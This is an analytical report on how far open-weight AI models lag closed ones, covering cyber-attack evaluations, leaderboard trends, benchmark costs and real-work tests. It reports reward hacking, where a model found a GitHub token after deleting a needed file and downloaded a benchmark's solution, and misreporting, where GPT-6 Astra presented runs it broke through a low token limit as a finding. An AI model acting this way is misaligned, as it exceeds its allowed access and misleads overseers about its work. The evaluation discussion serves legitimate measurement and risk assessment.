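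On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills but closer overall to GPT-5.2, which was released two months before Opus 4.6. One evaluator can therefore get different lags for the same model depending on the skills tested.

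AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

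On this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

Small differences in reliability can produce large differences on a long attack. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95%, and that a run ends at the first failure. On single steps, the models look almost equal. In a 32-step attack, the first model finishes 0.98³² ≈ 52% of runs and the second 0.95³² ≈ 19%. On average, the first completes about 23 steps and the second about 15.

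Real attacks are less regular, because some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again. A single hard step could have stopped GLM-5.2. AISI can't tell from the runs whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has only a few simulated attacks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the arithmetic of reliability. Clark also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since Anthropic sells closed models.

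In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

In a second test, ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

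Barry's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, for GLM-5.3, is longer than the four months AISI reported in July for short tasks. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Barry's estimate may reflect those jumps, but the two measures differ too much to show that the lag grew.

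### Is the lag shrinking?

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open model on Chatbot Arena fell from about 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Percentages of an Arena rating mean little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage lead without changing how often any model wins. If the top ratings were around 1,300, the lead fell from about 104 points to 22, and the best closed model's expected win rate against the best open model fell from about 65% to 53%.

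Voters' preferences had therefore moved a long way towards open models. But the comparison ends a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when the lag measured on WeirdML was shortest, so it can't show whether the gap kept narrowing.

More recent Arena data shows model scores getting closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares the top model with lower-ranked ones between July 2024 and September 2026. The leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just due to a few companies releasing many similar models.

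These figures don't separate open models from closed ones. The 10th-ranked model could be closed, and the best open-weight model could hold any rank. A larger pool also narrows the gap between first place and any given lower rank. If a leaderboard grew from 100 models to 400 with the same bell-shaped spread of ability, the gap between first and 50th would shrink by about a quarter.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. A deficit ten points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Open developers could plausibly catch up this way, but closed developers that fall behind benefit too.

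#### Catching up in cycles

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then other developers work out the method and copy it. The analysis divides the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era has its own benchmarks, which count equally towards a combined score.

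By this measure, open-weight models took until July 2024 to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, the starting point for the first era. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

Three eras give only two ratios between catch-up times, and the result depends on which model's release the catch-up time is measured from. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would be about 30% shorter than in the reasoning era, well short of a drop by half.

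An open model can pass the first closed model of an era and still trail the current frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, it was six ECI points behind the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up their releases, from one every 120 days on average in the reasoning era to one every 51 days in the agent era. Catching up with the first closed model therefore took about two release intervals in the reasoning era and nearly three in the agent era.

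Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of benchmarks. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, DeepSeek's updated R1 had closed the gap with o1-preview by May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that after 11 months, open models still hadn't caught up with o1's advance on WeirdML. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own combined score, saying that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on it but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

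Cycles would explain why studies disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. A study that ends just after a strong open release, as Stanford's did, will find the lag shrinking, and one that starts there may find it growing. The halving is much less certain than the cycles.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin (*Prediction*, June 2026) measured how the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed over time. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a line of best fit projected that an open-weight model would match the best closed one around 3 December 2026.

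Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take this forecast very seriously. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. If the overall average had not changed at all, the other 17 lags would have grown by a mean of about 0.8 months.

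On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the best open-weight model by 31 points. These figures come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, so they don't test the forecast directly, since it used a different scale. Scores on the Intelligence Index don't suggest a tie either. Closed models held its top four places on 1 September, and in October version 5 put the leader 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

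The lag on the Progress Index was 93 days. The extrapolation was about three months too short and the flat average of five months was about two months too long, so assuming no change would have been the better forecast, though not a very accurate one.

A straight line is a poor model for the lag. It would give a negative lag from 4 December onwards, but a lag behind the overall frontier can't fall below zero. The lag reaches zero only when an open-weight release matches the current leader, and steady progress on older scores doesn't guarantee that.

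Mozilla's fit to METR's data implies a similar crossing. In that fit, open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would close the 1.74-fold gap in about 11 months, by the summer of 2027. But METR's November estimate is that the leading models' horizons double every 3.6 months. If closed models keep up that pace and open models stay at 3.9 months, the gap will grow.

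## What a frontier chart leaves out

A rising frontier line shows that AI has become more capable in practice only if the chart includes the best systems, their scores reflect what they can do, and those abilities carry over to real work. In 2026 there was evidence against all three assumptions.

### Models held back before release

A public leaderboard lags behind the frontier when developers have a working model well before they release it. OpenAI spent weeks previewing GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results and explaining why its hacking abilities needed stronger safeguards, according to the newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. By launch day, the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A chart that plots models by release date shows those abilities weeks after OpenAI had them.

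Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a similar case. Epoch AI and METR tested it before its release, according to *Epoch AI*, and it showed a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. But it holds none of the records in the May ECI table. The first generally available model of its tier was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's Benchmarks Are Self-Reported, Epoch AI's Evaluation Is Pending*. A chart limited to generally available models would therefore show the advance about two months late, a lag of about 2.3 points at a rate of 14 ECI points a year.

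These delays can also hide part of the closed models' lead. Suppose open-weight models are released 93 days after comparable closed models, and closed developers wait 60 days to release a finished model while open developers wait 20. The open developers are then 93 + 60 − 20 = 133 days behind in what they can build. People who need open weights must wait for the release, so they are 93 + 60 = 153 days behind the closed developers' internal models.

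If open and closed developers wait equally long to release their finished models, the lag between their public releases correctly measures the distance between them. The lag understates that distance if closed developers wait longer, which is plausible for models with dangerous hacking skills. Outsiders can't check, because companies rarely disclose when they finished a model.

### Filters and shortcuts

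Safety filters can make a model score below its ability. Anthropic screened prompts to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could have counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

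On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's Mythos model scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* attributes the difference to Fable 5's safeguards.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its suspension, a new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mercor, which runs the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model's score fell by about ten points to 54.8%. A frontier chart would still show the higher score from June.

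Shortcuts can inflate a model's score. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence audited its largest open model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Another model reviewed all 500 successful attempts and flagged 24 as reward hacking. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

In one flagged attempt, the model had to recover data from a database but accidentally deleted the file it needed. It then found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, located the benchmark's public files and downloaded the solution. Its score on that task was evidence of some resourcefulness, but not of the ability to recover data from a database.

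### The price of a record

A developer can also raise a score by using more compute on each task. Suppose the leading model has a 40% chance of solving each task and can reliably identify a correct solution. With up to four independent attempts per task, it would solve 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the tasks, raising the frontier by 47 percentage points without any change to the model.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the cost of benchmark performance changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They collected old Artificial Analysis price lists from the Internet Archive and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used. The method works like this:

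1. Multiply the tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time.
2. Remove any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.
3. Fit the logarithm of the cost to the date and the score, after converting the score with the inverse of the logistic function.
4. Use the date's coefficient to calculate how fast the cost falls at a fixed score.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
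|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software data are consistent with no progress at all. Prices also fell at different speeds within a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices overall were falling 13-fold a year.

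Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a new record takes 100 times as much computation as the last one, the new record costs ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending by comparing the trend in scores with and without an adjustment for cost. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year on the unadjusted trend, but only to about 66% at constant cost. On the logistic scale, roughly half of the progress came with higher spending.

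This doesn't prove that spending caused half the progress, because the more expensive models were also better in other ways. Adjusting for cost didn't change the trend among the seven record holders alone, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time. Cost mattered much less on the mathematics and software tests. On the mathematics test, models that cost $0.10 to run matched the results that $1 models had achieved about three months earlier.

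More recent records were also expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65 but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Fable 5.2 generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. According to Latent Space, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had the same price per token as Fable 5 but cost 20% more per task because it wrote longer answers.

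Cost also changes the comparison between open and closed models. In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low- and mid-cost part of the price–performance frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held most of the top scores. A buyer with a small budget could therefore find open models ahead, even though closed models led the frontier chart.

### What runs on consumer hardware

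Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the overall frontier within about a year. Later results suggest this delay depends heavily on the test.

The K2 Team lists a score of 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 78.2%. A small open model matched one of the best closed models on this test within eight months. At four bits per parameter, Qwen's weights would take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming graphics card, though this compression can lower scores and long tasks need extra memory.

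The same small model correctly answered only 15.6% of questions on a factual recall test, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model. One likely reason is that a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. Small models may therefore catch up sooner on tasks that depend on reasoning or running commands. That would be consistent with the 23-point gap Mozilla found on a broad index.

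### What one number merges

A single score can hide large differences between models. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared coding scores on SWE-bench Verified with science scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten developers. The five best coding models would look almost interchangeable on a coding leaderboard, where they were 1.3 points apart, but they were 9.1 points apart on science.

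Across all 34 models, coding and science scores had a correlation of 0.72, so either score explains about half of the variation in the other. A science score predicted from a coding score has a 95% range of about 16 points in each direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 13 points lower on science than predicted from its coding score.

A model's balance of abilities can also change with its settings. Moving GPT-5.4 from standard to very high reasoning effort raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to the level predicted from its coding score. Amin explains such patterns with a speculative analogy to phase transitions in physics, but the differences between scores don't depend on that analogy. Most of the scores came from the models' developers.

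A capability index combines more benchmarks, but what it measures may still be unclear. Researchers call this problem construct validity, or how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns examined it by applying a method from psychology to OpenLLM Leaderboard results, looking for hidden abilities behind scores that rise and fall together. The dominant ability Kearns found seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size.

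Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. It fitted the data better than the psychological method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method from computer science.

Larger models are often more capable, so an index that tracks size is still informative about capability, but it may not show which abilities improved. Kearns did not test the ECI, and repeating the analysis on leading closed models would be difficult because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

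### Finding errors in mathematics papers

Specialised tests can show gaps that a general index hides. The K2 Team built one called MathErrataBench, in which models look for errors in 200 mathematics papers. Most of the 717 known errors come from corrections the papers' authors made in later versions. The errors include broken proofs, faulty algorithms and claims stronger than the mathematics supports.

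| Model | Access | All errors found | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8% | 68.1% |

GPT-6 Astra found 555 of the known errors. Six open-weight models together found 526, counting every error that at least one of them reported.

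The scoring favours long lists because models aren't penalised for reporting errors that aren't there. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the others reported between two and seven. Together, the six open models therefore made at least 12 reports per paper, so Astra's advantage over the group isn't only due to more guesses. But the open models' short lists probably overlap on the most obvious errors, and each model might have found more with a longer list.

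The result also reflects GPT-6 Astra's performance more than that of closed models in general. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 overall and found more of the serious errors. It was just as close to Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 ran at medium effort and GLM-5.3 at its maximum. A chart of the best closed and open scores would show a gap of 26 points, but without Astra the gap would be less than three.

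### Tests based on real work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. Its staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would apply to human work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in November met this standard on any task.

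The two leading models roughly tied on the ECI, but on this test Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The previous round, in October, had 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. The next OpenAI model to take the test got the same score, although it was several points higher on the ECI, while Anthropic's score rose by 17 points. A higher index score therefore need not bring better results on a particular set of jobs, though with so few tasks, the comparison can't show that OpenAI's progress on the index had no practical value.

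A model can have a high average score without finishing any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, even if the rest of the work was good.

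The test can also miss progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but "none of the tasks" then excludes work that AI has already taken over.

Results on freelance projects suggest that a rising frontier does bring some practical gains. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

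Some of that rise came from a better scaffold. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the newer agents could operate graphical software and had a second agent criticise their work. Under the same new conditions, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 6.3% of projects, although it was a few ECI points behind Fable 5.

Even among benchmarks built to resemble work, a model's rank can also depend on the kind of work tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but was weak at software engineering. Epoch's test put the same model well behind Fable 5.2.

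Most work benchmarks also give models clear instructions and everything they need. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, and expect models with higher scores to be more useful. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, get information from colleagues and respond when plans change.

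### What has been shown to be possible

A frontier chart's focus on the best result is often an advantage for risk assessment. A security team needs to know whether any available model can carry out an attack, and weaker models or poor results at office work don't make that attack less dangerous. High costs may not protect much either, because a determined attacker can pay for many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

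In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The demonstration matters to Firefox's users even though GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills.

A record score is strong evidence of what models can do only if evaluators have ruled out cheating and measurement errors. A low frontier is weaker evidence of safety, because unreleased or unfiltered models may do better. The chart also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed outside the test.

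Risk assessors therefore need to track the price of a dangerous ability after a model first demonstrates it. If the cost of the Firefox attacks fell by a factor of five to ten in a year, as prices did on some benchmarks, an attack that cost $1,000 in October 2026 would cost $100 to $200 a year later.
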